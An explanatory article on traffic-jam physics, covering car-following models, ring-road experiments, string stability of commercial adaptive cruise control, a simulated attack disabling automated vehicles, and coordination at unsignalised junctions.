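At 40 cars per kilometre, the fastest-growing wave on a one-kilometre ring spans eight cars and doubles in about 12 seconds. A 10-centimetre error in spacing grows to more than 3 metres within a minute. At 60 cars per kilometre, the cars crawl evenly, because a small change in headway again makes little difference to the target speed. Flow peaks at about 30 cars per kilometre, just below the density at which uniform flow becomes unstable.

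### Why a late response overshoots

Suppose the car ahead slows by 1 metre per second and holds its new speed. The car behind is briefly still travelling faster, so its headway shrinks. By the time it has also slowed by 1 metre per second, it may be too close for that speed and have to slow further to drop back. It then drops back too far, speeds up late, and closes in again. If V is steep, each metre of headway lost during the delay requires a large correction in speed. Some overshoot occurs even when uniform flow is stable, but above the threshold each car's speed swings more than that of the car ahead.

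The equation contains no explicit reaction time. The physicist Nakayama and other originators of the model showed that its cars still follow changes ahead with a delay of about one second in most situations, which is close to the delay in real traffic. According to *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, adding a small reaction time makes almost no difference. An automated car with instant perception can therefore still cause jams if its software or drivetrain changes speed gradually.

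Traffic can stay stable over a wider range of densities if drivers also respond to the headway of the car in front. In *Generalized Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow*, a driver who sees that the car in front has little room expects it to brake and lowers their target speed in advance. Giving this second headway a weight p raises the threshold slope from a/2 to (a/2)(1 + 2p). In the example above, a p of 0.2 would narrow the unstable range to between 36 and 45 cars per kilometre. If p exceeds 0.5, however, uniform flow is always unstable.

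### Jams on a circular track

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published an experiment in which a jam formed on a circular track without bottlenecks. The expérience tested a claim by some traffic engineers that every jam starts at a bottleneck, even if nobody has found it. According to the Institute of Physics announcement, *An accident?* (2008), 22 cars drove round a 230-metre track while the drivers tried to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small variations in speed grew until some cars briefly stopped. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the jam took roughly ten minutes to appear, so five minutes of observation would have missed it.

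The density on that track was about 96 cars per kilometre. Finding the threshold requires testing several densities, so Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 on a 314-metre circular track inside the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. Fifty-two students took turns driving cars of the same model, again with a target of 30 km/h, while a laser scanner at the centre recorded every car's position five times a second.

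On the second day, traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars, but with 28 to 34, speeds varied widely and jams formed. Tadaki and colleagues therefore put the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of nearly stationary cars moved backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, roughly as fast as jams on real expressways. The critical density is about 25 cars per kilometre on a Japanese expressway where free-flowing cars average 120 km/h. Free-flowing cars on the ring averaged about 40 km/h, and cars travelling three times as fast need roughly three times the headway, so the two densities agree fairly well.

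On the first day, however, the drivers were extremely cautious, and the spread of speeds did not grow with density, even in sessions with 30 and 35 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left that day's sessions out of the main analysis, except for the warm-up runs with few cars. This was reasonable if the aim was to reproduce ordinary driving, but it means the estimate depends largely on one day. The first day's results also show that density alone does not determine whether a jam forms.

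The optimal velocity model suggests why caution helps. If the 15 in the example above becomes 10, cars choose a speed one-third lower at every headway, and the steepest slope falls from 1.5 to 1 per second. Uniform flow is then no longer unstable at any density, but the top speed falls from 107 km/h to about 72.

Later simulations support the idea that a single driving rule explains both experiments. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of driver behaviour to the recorded movements of Sugiyama's 22 drivers and averaged the results into one typical driver. They then simulated the Nagoya ring with small differences between drivers and no further fitting, and the model reproduced nearly all the group patterns, including how they changed with density.

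A ring favours jams in one respect, because a disturbance that leaves a stretch of road eventually comes back. *Stability Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic and Granular Flow* divides the unstable conditions on an open road into two kinds. A local disturbance spreads over the road in the first kind, while in the second it moves away and the place where it began returns to uniform flow.

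### Metastable flow and the drop in capacity

The criterion V′ > a/2 applies only to very small disturbances. Uniform flow that is stable by this criterion can still be metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances but a large enough one causes a jam. Helbing and Moussaid (2008), in *Analytical Calculation of Critical Perturbation Amplitudes and Critical Densities*, describe five ranges of density, separated by four critical values.

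| Density | Small disturbance | Large disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Below ρ₁ | Dies out | Dies out |
| ρ₁ to ρ₂ | Dies out | Creates a jam |
| ρ₂ to ρ₃ | Creates jams | Creates jams |
| ρ₃ to ρ₄ | Dies out | Creates stop-and-go traffic |
| Above ρ₄ | Dies out | Dies out |

In the worked example, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are 32 and 54 cars per kilometre. The disturbance needed to start a jam is vanishingly small at ρ₂ and grows as the density falls towards ρ₁. Helbing and Moussaid compare this to supersaturated vapour, which condenses only once a droplet of a certain size has formed.

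The Nagoya data show signs of metastable flow. With 28 to 30 cars, some 45-second measurements fitted the free-flow curve and others fitted the jammed-flow line at the same density.

Metastability also makes the state of a road depend on its history, which physicists call hysteresis. Helbing and Moussaid calculated the effect in a deliberately unrealistic version of the optimal velocity model, where a car aims for its free speed v⁰ if its headway exceeds a safe distance d₀, and aims to stop otherwise. The highest possible flow is v⁰/d₀. Once there is a jam, however, cars leave it one at a time, with a delay T between one departure and the next, and the flow out of the jam is only

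1/(d₀/v⁰ + T/2)

In this model, T is about 1.6 times the response time. If v⁰ is 30 metres per second, d₀ is 45 metres and the response time is half a second, the maximum flow is 2,400 cars per hour and the flow out of a jam is about 1,900. Traffic engineers call the difference the capacity drop.

Suppose 2,200 cars an hour are using this road without trouble when someone brakes hard enough to start a jam. Only 1,900 cars an hour can leave the jam, so it grows by 300 cars an hour. It shrinks only after demand falls below 1,900. If each car responded in 0.1 seconds, about 2,280 cars an hour would leave the jam. Quick-starting automated cars could therefore reduce the capacity drop even if they did not prevent the jam.

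### Random braking

In the optimal velocity model, perfectly even traffic stays even until something disturbs it. The Nagel–Schreckenberg model generates its own disturbances by making cars slow at random. It divides the road into cells, usually 7.5 metres long, and moves every car once per simulated second. A car first speeds up by one cell per second unless it is already at the limit, usually five. It then lowers its speed, if necessary, to the number of empty cells ahead. With probability p, it slows by one more cell per second, and then it moves.

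Without random braking, each car needs six cells to travel at the speed limit: its own and five empty ones ahead. A ring with up to one car per six cells, or 22 cars per kilometre, therefore settles into free flow. With random braking, a car sometimes slows even with room ahead. If traffic is dense enough, the next car arrives before the first has regained its speed, and a jam begins without any outside cause. According to *Density fluctuations and phase separation in a traffic flow model*, traffic separates into free and jammed regions above a critical density that depends on the braking probability p. This density is lower than the one at which flow is greatest, so a road in this model already contains jams when flow peaks.

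Physicists disagree about how abrupt the change is. Tadaki and colleagues think the transition on their ring looks first-order, meaning that the system jumps between states, as water does when it boils. They add that it differs from ordinary boiling because the cars and the jams are both moving. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the new state grows from nothing as the density passes its critical value. *Density Fluctuations and Phase Transition in the Nagel-Schreckenberg Traffic Flow Model* uses the share of cars in jammed regions as an order parameter and finds that it rises in a straight line from zero, which suggests a continuous transition. Roters and Lübeck, in *Critical behavior of a traffic flow model*, also conclude that the transition is probably continuous, but say that nobody has found a convincing order parameter that is zero below the critical density, because random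 braking creates small, short-lived jams there too.

The two kinds of transition can look alike from a car, since traffic gets much worse over a narrow range of density in both. The practical difference is hysteresis, which means that after a first-order transition, returning to the density at which the jam formed is not enough to clear it.

### Two phases or three

The physicist Boris Kerner argues that dividing traffic into free and jammed flow leaves out a phase. Studying measurements from German motorways, he concluded that congested traffic takes two forms. In what he calls synchronised flow, cars travel slowly but mostly keep moving, speeds are similar across lanes, and the front of the congestion usually stays at a bottleneck such as an entrance ramp. In a wide moving jam, cars almost stop, and the jam travels upstream at a steady speed, even past other bottlenecks. Kerner holds that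 free flow first breaks down into synchronised flow, and that moving jams normally develop from there. (Synchronised flow is congested, unlike the solid block of cars and lorries, which still travels near the lorries' top speed.)

His theory also rejects the assumption that each headway has one target speed. Drivers in synchronised flow accept a range of gaps at the same speed, so plotted measurements of flow and density cover an area instead of following a curve. A road then has no single capacity, because over a range of flows breakdown is possible but not certain, and it becomes more likely as flow increases.

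Critics, including Dirk Helbing and Martin Treiber, reply that simpler models can reproduce the observed patterns if they include ramps and a realistic mixture of vehicles. Lorries and cars keep different gaps, as do cautious and aggressive drivers, and these differences would scatter the measurements even if each driver followed a fixed curve. They attribute the different forms of congestion to the strength of the bottleneck and the amount of traffic arriving at it. They also object that Kerner's definitions do not always make clear which phase a stretch of traffic is in.

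The ring experiments cannot settle this dispute, because a single lane without ramps has no bottleneck and no other lane to synchronise with. They do provide evidence on the narrower question of whether jams of slow cars are a separate phase from jams with stopped ones. Both kinds occurred in Nagoya, and their plots of flow against density looked different. Tadaki and colleagues attributed the difference to the measurement method rather than a separate phase, because the method counts only cars that pass a point and so misses stopped ones.

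Kerner's view has some appeal for anyone who has to set a limit on traffic, whether or not a third phase exists. If flow is metastable, a breakdown depends on a chance disturbance, so an engineer can only choose how likely a breakdown may be.

### Phase transitions with a few dozen cars

A phase transition is sharp only in very large systems, so on a small ring the spread of speeds changes smoothly with density, though perhaps very steeply. Chance can also create or dissolve a jam. With 34 cars in Nagoya, jams appeared and disappeared within one session. A small ring also limits how precisely anyone can locate the threshold, because each additional car on a 314-metre ring raises the density by about 3 cars per kilometre.

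A phase transition in a finite line of cars is therefore a claim about what happens as the line gets larger. If the ring and the number of cars grow in proportion, the range of densities over which traffic alternates between free and jammed flow should narrow, and each state should last longer. Experiments with 20 or 30 cars are consistent with this, but only simulations have followed the trend to large numbers of cars.

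A small enough ring can also remove the instability. The longest wave that fits on a ring of N cars has θ = 2π/N, so the slope needed for growth is a/(1 + cos(2π/N)). For 22 cars, this is only 2 per cent above a/2. But in the worked example, where a is 2 per second and the slope never exceeds 1.5, a ring of five cars would need a slope of 1.53. Five cars would therefore return to even spacing after a small disturbance at any density, and a test with five would miss the growing waves that could form with six or more.

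### Agents that learn their own rules

The cars in these models follow fixed rules, but the simulated particles in *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter* (Bektas, Alsina and Rulands, 2025) learn theirs. The simulation had 200 particles on a ring of sites, each with its own neural network. At each move, the network received as input which of the ten sites on either side were occupied, and chose whether the particle hopped one site left or right. A hop to an empty site earned a reward of 1, and a hop to an occupied site brought a penalty of 100. The networks trained repeatedly on their own particles' recent moves, so each particle had to learn to avoid others that were also learning.

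When the density (the average fraction of sites occupied by particles) was below 0.3, all the particles came to move in the same direction. Collisions became rare, and at a density of 0.1 the average reward rose to nearly the best possible value. At densities of 0.3 and above, the particles split into two groups moving in opposite directions, and the groups were more evenly balanced than would be expected by chance. At high density, the average reward rose at first, then fell at about the time the two groups formed.

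Bektas and colleagues propose that a particle loses more from repeated collisions with the same neighbour than from scattered ones, because rewards in the near future count for more than distant ones. It therefore learns to get away from its neighbours quickly by moving differently from the average. This tendency is weak at low density, where ordinary avoidance keeps the particles aligned, but it dominates at high density. Each particle's response makes sense given what the others are doing, but together they form two streams that keep colliding.

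Bektas and colleagues tested whether the particles had learned a different rule for crowded conditions by writing simplified equations of motion with the same forces at every density. The same switch appeared at a density of about 0.25, so changing the number of sites relative to the number of particles was enough to change the outcome.

These particles are very different from cars because they can reverse at any moment, cannot stand still, and survive collisions. But the study shows that an agent can score almost perfectly on its own reward at one density while copies trained in the same way do badly together at another. Changing the network size, the learning rate or the weight on future rewards made no qualitative difference, so the effect does not seem to depend on one particular setting.

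### Mixed traffic and disabled vehicles

In *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues simulated human-driven and automated vehicles on a three-lane road. The human drivers preferred different speeds, with an average of 29 metres per second, and took 2 seconds to respond, a figure taken from videos and published records of real traffic. The automated vehicles all preferred 29 metres per second, and the researchers assumed they would respond in 0.1 seconds. Vehicles changed lanes if this would let them and their neighbours travel closer to their preferred speeds.

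Flow peaked at about 30 vehicles per kilometre of lane when all the drivers were human. When all the vehicles were automated, it peaked at nearly the same density but almost 20 per cent higher. At high densities, an even mixture of the two flowed more steadily than human drivers alone.

Vivek and colleagues then modelled an attack in which hackers disabled every automated vehicle at once. When half the vehicles were automated, peak flow fell by nearly 60 per cent, and traffic stopped altogether above 20 vehicles per kilometre of lane. In this model, flow dropped substantially once disabled vehicles made up more than 10 to 20 per cent of the total, a share at which automation had brought little benefit before the attack.

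The collapse has a geometric cause. Drivers can weave around disabled vehicles until some happen to line up across all three lanes and block everyone behind them. Physicists call the formation of a connected barrier like this percolation. Vivek and colleagues scattered obstacles at random on a road and calculated how often the obstacles formed a barrier. The result matched the share of simulations in which traffic stopped. It also matched in a multi-lane Nagel–Schreckenberg model, which has quite different driving rules.

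A barrier across three lanes requires three disabled vehicles in roughly the same place, so at low densities the expected number of barriers grows with the cube of the density of disabled vehicles. Halving that density leaves about one-eighth as many barriers. This is why Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing vehicles among separate communication networks. With ten networks, an attack on one would disable a tenth of the vehicles, and traffic could generally continue.

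The hack is a common-cause failure, but whether the road closes depends on where the vehicles stop relative to one another, and no single vehicle's record would show that.

### How the share of automated cars moves the threshold

Vivek and colleagues use "critical density" for the density at which flow peaks. In their model, this density depends on the cars' preferred speed and the distance at which they begin to slow for one another. Response time cancels out of the formula for steady automated traffic, which helps explain why automation hardly changes the critical density. Response time does, however, affect the density at which uniform flow becomes unstable.

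The optimal velocity model gives a simple estimate of when mixed traffic becomes unstable. Suppose all the cars on a long ring have the same V(h), but human-driven cars take 0.5 seconds to respond and automated ones take 0.1 seconds. For long waves, the earlier criterion still applies with the average response time in place of 1/a, so uniform flow is unstable if the slope of V exceeds 1 divided by twice that average.

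| Share of automated cars | Average response time (s) | Slope needed for instability (per second) | Unstable range (cars per km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 32–54 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 1.19 | 33–50 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 1.47 | 38–42 |
| 42% or more | 0.33 or less | 1.50 or more | None |

Automating the first fifth of the fleet barely changes the density at which flow becomes unstable, but automating the second fifth nearly removes the instability. The order of the cars makes no difference in this calculation. If automated cars respond more slowly than people do, the same formula predicts a wider unstable range, and measurements of how disturbances grow along lines of production cars suggest that a fast response can't be assumed.

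Automated cars can also move the threshold by choosing a lower speed. Shen and colleagues simulated connected automated cars on the Nagoya ring, with a central controller that adjusted the cars' preferred speed to the density. The controller searched for settings that gave high flow with little stop-and-go motion, and both improved substantially. In a simplified case where every car obeys the controller and there is no randomness, they report that the best speed at each density lies exactly on the curve where the traffic changes from one kind of behaviour to another. Maximising flow this way brings traffic right up to the threshold, so a real controller would need a margin for drivers who respond more slowly than the model assumes.

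## Do production automated cars damp a disturbance or amplify it?

Researchers who tested production cars with ACC between 2014 and 2021 mostly found that a line of them amplifies a disturbance. The cars also responded much more slowly than researchers often assume in simulations. Vivek and colleagues gave their simulated automated vehicles a response time of 0.1 seconds, while ACC systems tested in Europe took 1.6 to 2.7 seconds.

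A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one car to the next. In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) distinguish string stability from the weaker condition of local stability, which means that a single follower returns to its proper gap after a disturbance if the car ahead drives steadily. A locally stable car can still brake slightly harder than the car in front, and in a long line these small excesses multiply.

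### How a ripple passes from car to car

Researchers often model ACC with the law

acceleration = k₁(g − g₀ − τv) + k₂(v_leader − v)

where g is the gap, g₀ the gap at a standstill, v the car's speed and τ the time gap it aims for. The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the speed of the car ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car makes each correction.

Now let the leader's speed rise and fall regularly around a steady value, with a frequency of ω radians per second. If w is the leader's deviation from the steady speed and u is the follower's, the gap changes at the rate w − u. Differentiating the law once gives

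u″ + (k₁τ + k₂)u′ + k₁u = k₂w′ + k₁w

For a regular ripple, each differentiation amounts to multiplying by iω. The size of the follower's ripple divided by the leader's is the amplification per car, G, and

G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + ω²(k₁τ + k₂)²]

The ripple doesn't grow if the top of this fraction is no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling leaves

ω² ≥ k₁(2 − k₁τ² − 2k₂τ)

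Fast ripples always meet this condition. Ripples of every frequency, however slow, meet it only if

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

If k₂ is zero, the car does not respond to the leader's speed, and the law becomes the optimal velocity model with a = k₁τ and a slope V′ of 1/τ. The condition becomes k₁τ² ≥ 2, which is equivalent to V′ ≤ a/2, the earlier criterion for uniform flow on a ring.

Values of k₁ = 0.05 per second squared, k₂ = 0.2 per second and τ = 1.5 seconds are typical of those researchers have fitted to real cars. With these values the sum is about 0.71, far below 2, and ripples with periods longer than 25 seconds grow. Amplification is greatest at a period of about 39 seconds, where each car enlarges the ripple by a factor of 1.18. At that period, a ripple of 1 km/h grows to about 5 km/h over ten cars and 27 km/h over twenty.

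Increasing the time gap τ to about 3.5 seconds would stabilise this line. For cars 5 metres long at 108 km/h, that would reduce the flow from 2,160 cars per hour to just under 1,000, even with g₀ set to zero. Raising k₂ to 0.63, more than three times its value in the example, would also stabilise the line.

Real systems also act on measurements that are slightly out of date. If a car knows its own speed at once but receives the gap and the leader's speed d seconds late, the condition for very slow ripples becomes

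k₁τ(τ − 2d) + 2k₂(τ − d) ≥ 2

A half-second delay lowers the example's sum from 0.71 to 0.44. If the delay is longer than the time gap, both terms are negative, so no positive k₁ and k₂ can make the line of cars string stable.

### Tests of production cars

For *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data* (2014), Milanés and Shladover tested Infiniti M56 cars with factory-fitted ACC. A program varied the lead car's speed between 92 and 106 km/h, gently at first and then with accelerations of up to about 1 metre per second squared. A single follower set to a time gap of 1.1 seconds mostly stayed within 0.1 seconds of it, which most drivers would probably consider good following. But the follower responded late and overshot after each acceleration, and harder accelerations produced larger overshoots. When four of the cars drove in a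 line, the speed variations grew from each car to the next.

That experiment showed the instability directly in a line of cars, but researchers can also fit the law to one follower and calculate what a line would do. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, did this for a 2015 luxury electric sedan. The sedan followed another car through nine speed patterns, at both its closest and its furthest gap setting. They fitted the law to the first half of each run and checked it against the second half, where the typical error in speed was 0.2 to 0.3 metres per second. Both settings failed the test for string stability.

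| Line of identical cars | k₁τ² + 2k₂τ | Ripples that grow | Greatest amplification per car | Growth over ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.71 | Periods over 25 s | 1.18, at 39 s | 5.2 times |
| Electric sedan, closest setting (τ = 0.5 s) | 0.48 | Periods over 18 s | 1.15, at 31 s | 4.2 times |
| Electric sedan, furthest setting (τ = 1.7 s) | 0.95 | Periods over 53 s | 1.05, at 101 s | 1.6 times |

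Gunter and colleagues then simulated a long line of these sedans behind a car that braked suddenly from about 80 km/h and recovered after a few seconds. A line of 15 sedans amplified the slowdown at the closest setting and damped it at the furthest. But even at the furthest setting, the disturbance began to grow again in lines of more than about 30. A short dip in speed consists largely of fast ripples, which soon die out at that setting. The slow ripples start small and grow by no more than 5 per cent per car, so they take many cars to become noticeable. A track test with 15 cars could therefore make this system look string stable.

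Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, then tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. This time they included a delay in the law, and the fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. All seven models were string unstable at both their closest and furthest settings. Even without the delay, the fitted constants gave values of k₁τ² + 2k₂τ between 0.30 and 0.89. For two of the models at the closest setting, the fitted delay was longer than the time gap, so changing k₁ and k₂ alone could not have made them string stable.

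They checked one of these two models with a real line of eight vehicles. A computer-controlled lead vehicle slowed quickly from 50 to 44 miles per hour (80 to 71 km/h), and seven identical cars followed with ACC at the closest setting. Each car braked more than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 miles per hour, the minimum for its ACC, and its driver had to take over. The dip in speed had grown from 6 miles per hour to 25, by an average of about 23 per cent per car. The simulation had predicted a smaller dip that would have left the ACC on, so in this case fitting the law to one follower underestimated the instability.

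### Lines of different makes

Most lines of ACC cars on a real road contain several makes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested lines like these and published the data as OpenACC. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) describes the database. The first version covers 11 models with ACC. Two of the test campaigns were on motorways in northern Italy, with up to five cars in a line, and a third used five cars from four makers on the AstaZero test track in Sweden.

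At their shortest settings, the cars kept about 0.9 to 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. To estimate response times, Makridis and colleagues shifted the record of a follower's acceleration in time until it best matched the difference in speed between the two cars. Every model took longer to respond than its shortest time gap. (This response time is not the same as the delay d above, because it also includes the time a car takes to correct its gap gradually.)

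On the Swedish track, the driver of the lead car lowered the speed set on its ACC and then raised it. The swings in speed grew along the line, particularly when the followers used short gaps. The shortest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, also fell from car to car. It was still 4 seconds for the last car, well above the 1.5 seconds that researchers often treat as dangerous. Makridis and colleagues expected a longer line to reach dangerous values even if the leader braked only mildly.

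Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, tested a longer line of ten cars from seven makers at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. On one of the two tracks, a robotic lead car braked at 3 metres per second squared, then accelerated at 1. The researchers changed the order of the cars and their gap settings between runs. These lines were also string unstable. Nobody crashed, but in several cases a driver or an automatic emergency brake intervened. The researchers note that this doesn't prove a crash was imminent, since the interventions may have been overcautious.

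They conclude that their results put "a gravestone on any hope" that the ACC cars then on sale would benefit motorway traffic. This goes somewhat beyond their own experiment, which covered speeds of 30 to 60 km/h and fairly sharp braking. But the Italian and American tests, which included motorway speeds and milder disturbances, also found instability.

Cars on public roads have shown the same problem. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a Dutch test in which Knoop and others drove a line of seven cars with ACC and lane-centring for almost 500 kilometres. Other drivers kept cutting in, but when the cars did stay together, lines of more than three or four became so unstable that they risked a collision.

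Researchers agree less about long gaps. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, a later analysis of the OpenACC data found that longer time gaps promoted string stability. Yet all seven American models failed the stability test even at their longest gap settings. The disagreement may come partly from the methods as well as from differences between the cars. A track test with a few cars shows whether one particular disturbance grows over a short distance, while the fitted law also covers very slow ripples that might need dozens of cars to become visible. The longer setting may well be an improvement for a driver in a line of five cars, even if it doesn't pass the formal test.

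### Comparison with human drivers

ACC can be string unstable and still amplify disturbances less than people do. The ring experiments showed that human drivers can turn small variations into a jam, and Gunter and colleagues say that the unstable systems they tested might outperform humans. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also leaves this possibility open.

Some evidence suggests that they damp it. Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* reports closed-course experiments in which Ford and Vanderbilt University scientists compared drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) with drivers not using it. They concluded that ACC could reduce phantom jams. Ford sells ACC, which is a reason to treat the result with some caution but not to dismiss it.

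In the Italian tests, by contrast, ACC amplified the leader's changes of speed along the five-car line, whereas human drivers absorbed them. Makridis and colleagues suggest that this is because an attentive driver can see many cars ahead and ease off early, while a commercial ACC system detects only one or sometimes two. In a separate comparison on the same route, three cars used 2.7 to 20.5 per cent more energy at the wheels under ACC than under human control.

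However, the few drivers in these tests knew they were in an experiment, so they were probably more attentive than commuters. In Hungary, the organisers also warned drivers by radio about possible dangers further ahead. The tests show that people can do better than these ACC systems, but not that they usually do.

### Why a maker might accept instability

Carmakers keep their ACC software secret, so outsiders have to infer the reasons for its design from how the cars behave. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to makers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, since smooth systems respond slowly.

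The ACC law shows why these aims conflict. In the worked example, raising k₂ from 0.2 to 0.63 makes the line string stable at the same time gap. But an error of 1 metre per second in the measured speed difference would then cause 0.63 metres per second squared of needless braking or acceleration, instead of 0.2. Passengers would feel this as jerkiness. Averaging the sensor readings over a longer time reduces the errors but adds delay, which makes the line less stable.

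Larger gaps would avoid the jerkiness, but other drivers tend to cut into them, which is why the European researchers chose the shortest settings on Italian motorways. The 3.5-second gap needed in the example is also far above the 0.8 to 2.2 seconds in ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC.

Instability mainly affects the drivers behind, who have to cope with the amplified braking. The buyer notices whether the car follows smoothly and keeps a convenient gap. When few cars had ACC, long lines of them must have been rare, so carmakers had little commercial reason to test for instability. Regulators treated ACC as a comfort feature, so they gave carmakers no reason to test for it either.

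An ACC system tuned for comfort can still make passengers uncomfortable when cars follow one another in a line. The European ACC cars generally accelerated and braked gently under steady conditions, but they responded late to disturbances and so braked sharply. The Joint Research Centre organised a second test with a longer line of cars partly because passengers in the following cars had felt uncomfortable during the first.

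### What the test for small ripples leaves out

The test assumes that a car can always accelerate or brake as much as its control law requires, but real cars have limits. Under ACC, the Infinitis could accelerate at no more than 1 metre per second squared and brake at no more than 2.8. In the worked example, a ripple with a period of 39 seconds reaches the acceleration limit when the speed swings by about 6 metres per second either way. A ripple that starts at half a metre per second grows to that size over about 15 cars. Cars further back can still brake harder than the one ahead, but they can't accelerate as hard as the control law requires, so the ripple becomes lopsided and the formula no longer predicts its growth.

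The speed a driver sets also limits how much a disturbance can grow, because a car set only just above the speed of the traffic can't overshoot much when it accelerates. Gunter and colleagues avoided this effect in their test of the electric sedan by setting its ACC 5 miles per hour above the leader's top speed. That was sensible for measuring how the car follows, but many drivers set a speed close to that of the traffic, so some disturbances may grow less than the fitted law implies.

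For a line of different cars, the total amplification at each frequency is the product of the individual cars' amplifications. A ripple with a period of 31 seconds grows by about 15 per cent in the electric sedan at its closest setting and shrinks by about 14 per cent at its furthest. If the settings alternated along the line, the ripple would stay roughly the same size. A ripple with a period of 100 seconds would still grow, because both settings amplify it. Any mixture of cars that fail the test amplifies the slowest ripples, because each car amplifies every ripple slower than some limit.

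Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish strict from weak string stability. In a strictly stable line, each car's largest deviation from the steady speed is smaller than that of the car ahead. Weak stability only requires the last car to deviate less than the first follower, so one car can amplify a disturbance if others reduce it again. Traffic engineers may be satisfied with weak stability, but whether a line has it depends on which cars are in the line and which one is counted as the last.

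Human drivers also break up lines of ACC cars. If half the cars on a road used ACC and were mixed at random, only about one in a thousand groups of ten consecutive cars would consist entirely of ACC cars. If 90 per cent used ACC, about a third would. But disturbances can grow in mixed traffic too. Suppose each ACC car amplifies a disturbance by 18 per cent and each attentive human driver reduces it by 5 per cent. The disturbance then grows on average once ACC cars make up more than about a quarter of the traffic. The 5 per cent figure is only illustrative, and if human drivers also amplify the disturbance, it grows whatever the share of ACC cars.

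### Newer ACC, hands-free systems and robotaxis

The cars in the American and European tests were mostly from model years 2015 to 2019, and the Infinitis were older. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial ACC was not string stable, but they were reviewing this earlier evidence, not tests of newer cars. Their conclusion is a reasonable starting point for ordinary ACC, but it can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 robotaxi or hands-free system with different sensors and software.

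Newer cars could perform better for several reasons. Ciuffo and colleagues had the impression from earlier campaigns that electric cars did somewhat better than petrol and diesel ones, perhaps because electric motors respond faster. An electric motor alone is not enough, since the 2015 sedan had one and failed at both settings. Better use of sensors may matter more. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) find in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* that monitoring two vehicles ahead by radar is enough for string stability in a wide range of scenarios. Engineers are also still designing controllers that damp waves, as in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026).

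A robotaxi may be able to track several vehicles ahead, as an attentive driver does, and its operator can use software to change how the whole fleet follows other vehicles. But an operator that wants a smooth ride for passengers faces much the same trade-off as a carmaker.

Outside researchers would not need access to a car's software to measure whether it damps or amplifies a disturbance. They could vary a lead car's speed by a few kilometres per hour, with periods from about 20 to 100 seconds, and record the speed of the automated car behind it. If the follower's speed varied more than the leader's at any period, a line of identical cars would amplify oscillations of that period. Each run would have to last several minutes, because a short braking test contains too little of the slow oscillations that grow in long lines.

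## What happens when autonomous vehicles must give way to one another?

In a line of cars, the car behind adjusts to the car in front, so it is always clear which one has to respond. At a crossing, neither car is in front, so each has to predict what the other will do, and each one's choice depends on the other's. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) explains that vehicles at junctions without signals rely on local priority rules, such as giving way to the right, and on watching other road users whose intentions they only partly know.

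*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), uses two terms from computer science. Safety means that something bad never happens, such as a collision at a junction, and liveness means that something good eventually does, such as every car getting across. Starvation means that a car waits indefinitely while others keep crossing. A car can do a lot for safety by stopping, but it can't ensure liveness on its own, because whether it gets across depends on the other cars.

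### Channel capture at a single junction

*Emergent Crossing Regimes of Identical Autonomous Vehicles at an Uncontrolled Intersection* (Safarov, Kent and colleagues, 2021) simulated two ring roads that cross once, with no signals and no priority for either road. Each ring carried 30 identical automated cars, and the researchers varied density by changing the rings' length. Each run covered one hour of driving.

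Away from the junction, each car followed the one ahead with a time gap of 1.6 seconds and a desired speed of 13 metres per second (47 km/h). This following rule was string stable at every density tested, so any trouble had to come from the crossing. At the junction, a car checked whether it had time to cross ahead of the conflicting car or behind it, and stopped if it could do neither. The time required included a two-second buffer in front of each vehicle to prevent collisions and keep passengers comfortable.

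The cars started evenly spaced, with one road shifted by half a headway so that cars from the two roads would reach the crossing alternately. For them to keep alternating without slowing down, the headway on each road must be at least

2(l + w) + 2vb

where l is the length of a car, w the width of the road, v the speed and b the buffer. With l = 4.4 metres, w = 4 metres, b = 2 seconds and a speed of about 12.6 metres per second, the minimum headway is 67 metres, which is about 15 cars per kilometre.

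| Density on each road (cars per km) | What happened at the junction |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 | Cars from the two roads crossed alternately without slowing |
| 15 to 20 | One road dominated for a while, but cars from the other sometimes found a gap |
| Above 20 | One road flowed without a break, and the other stood still |

Safarov and colleagues call the last pattern channel capture. Either road could win, depending on small details of the starting positions.

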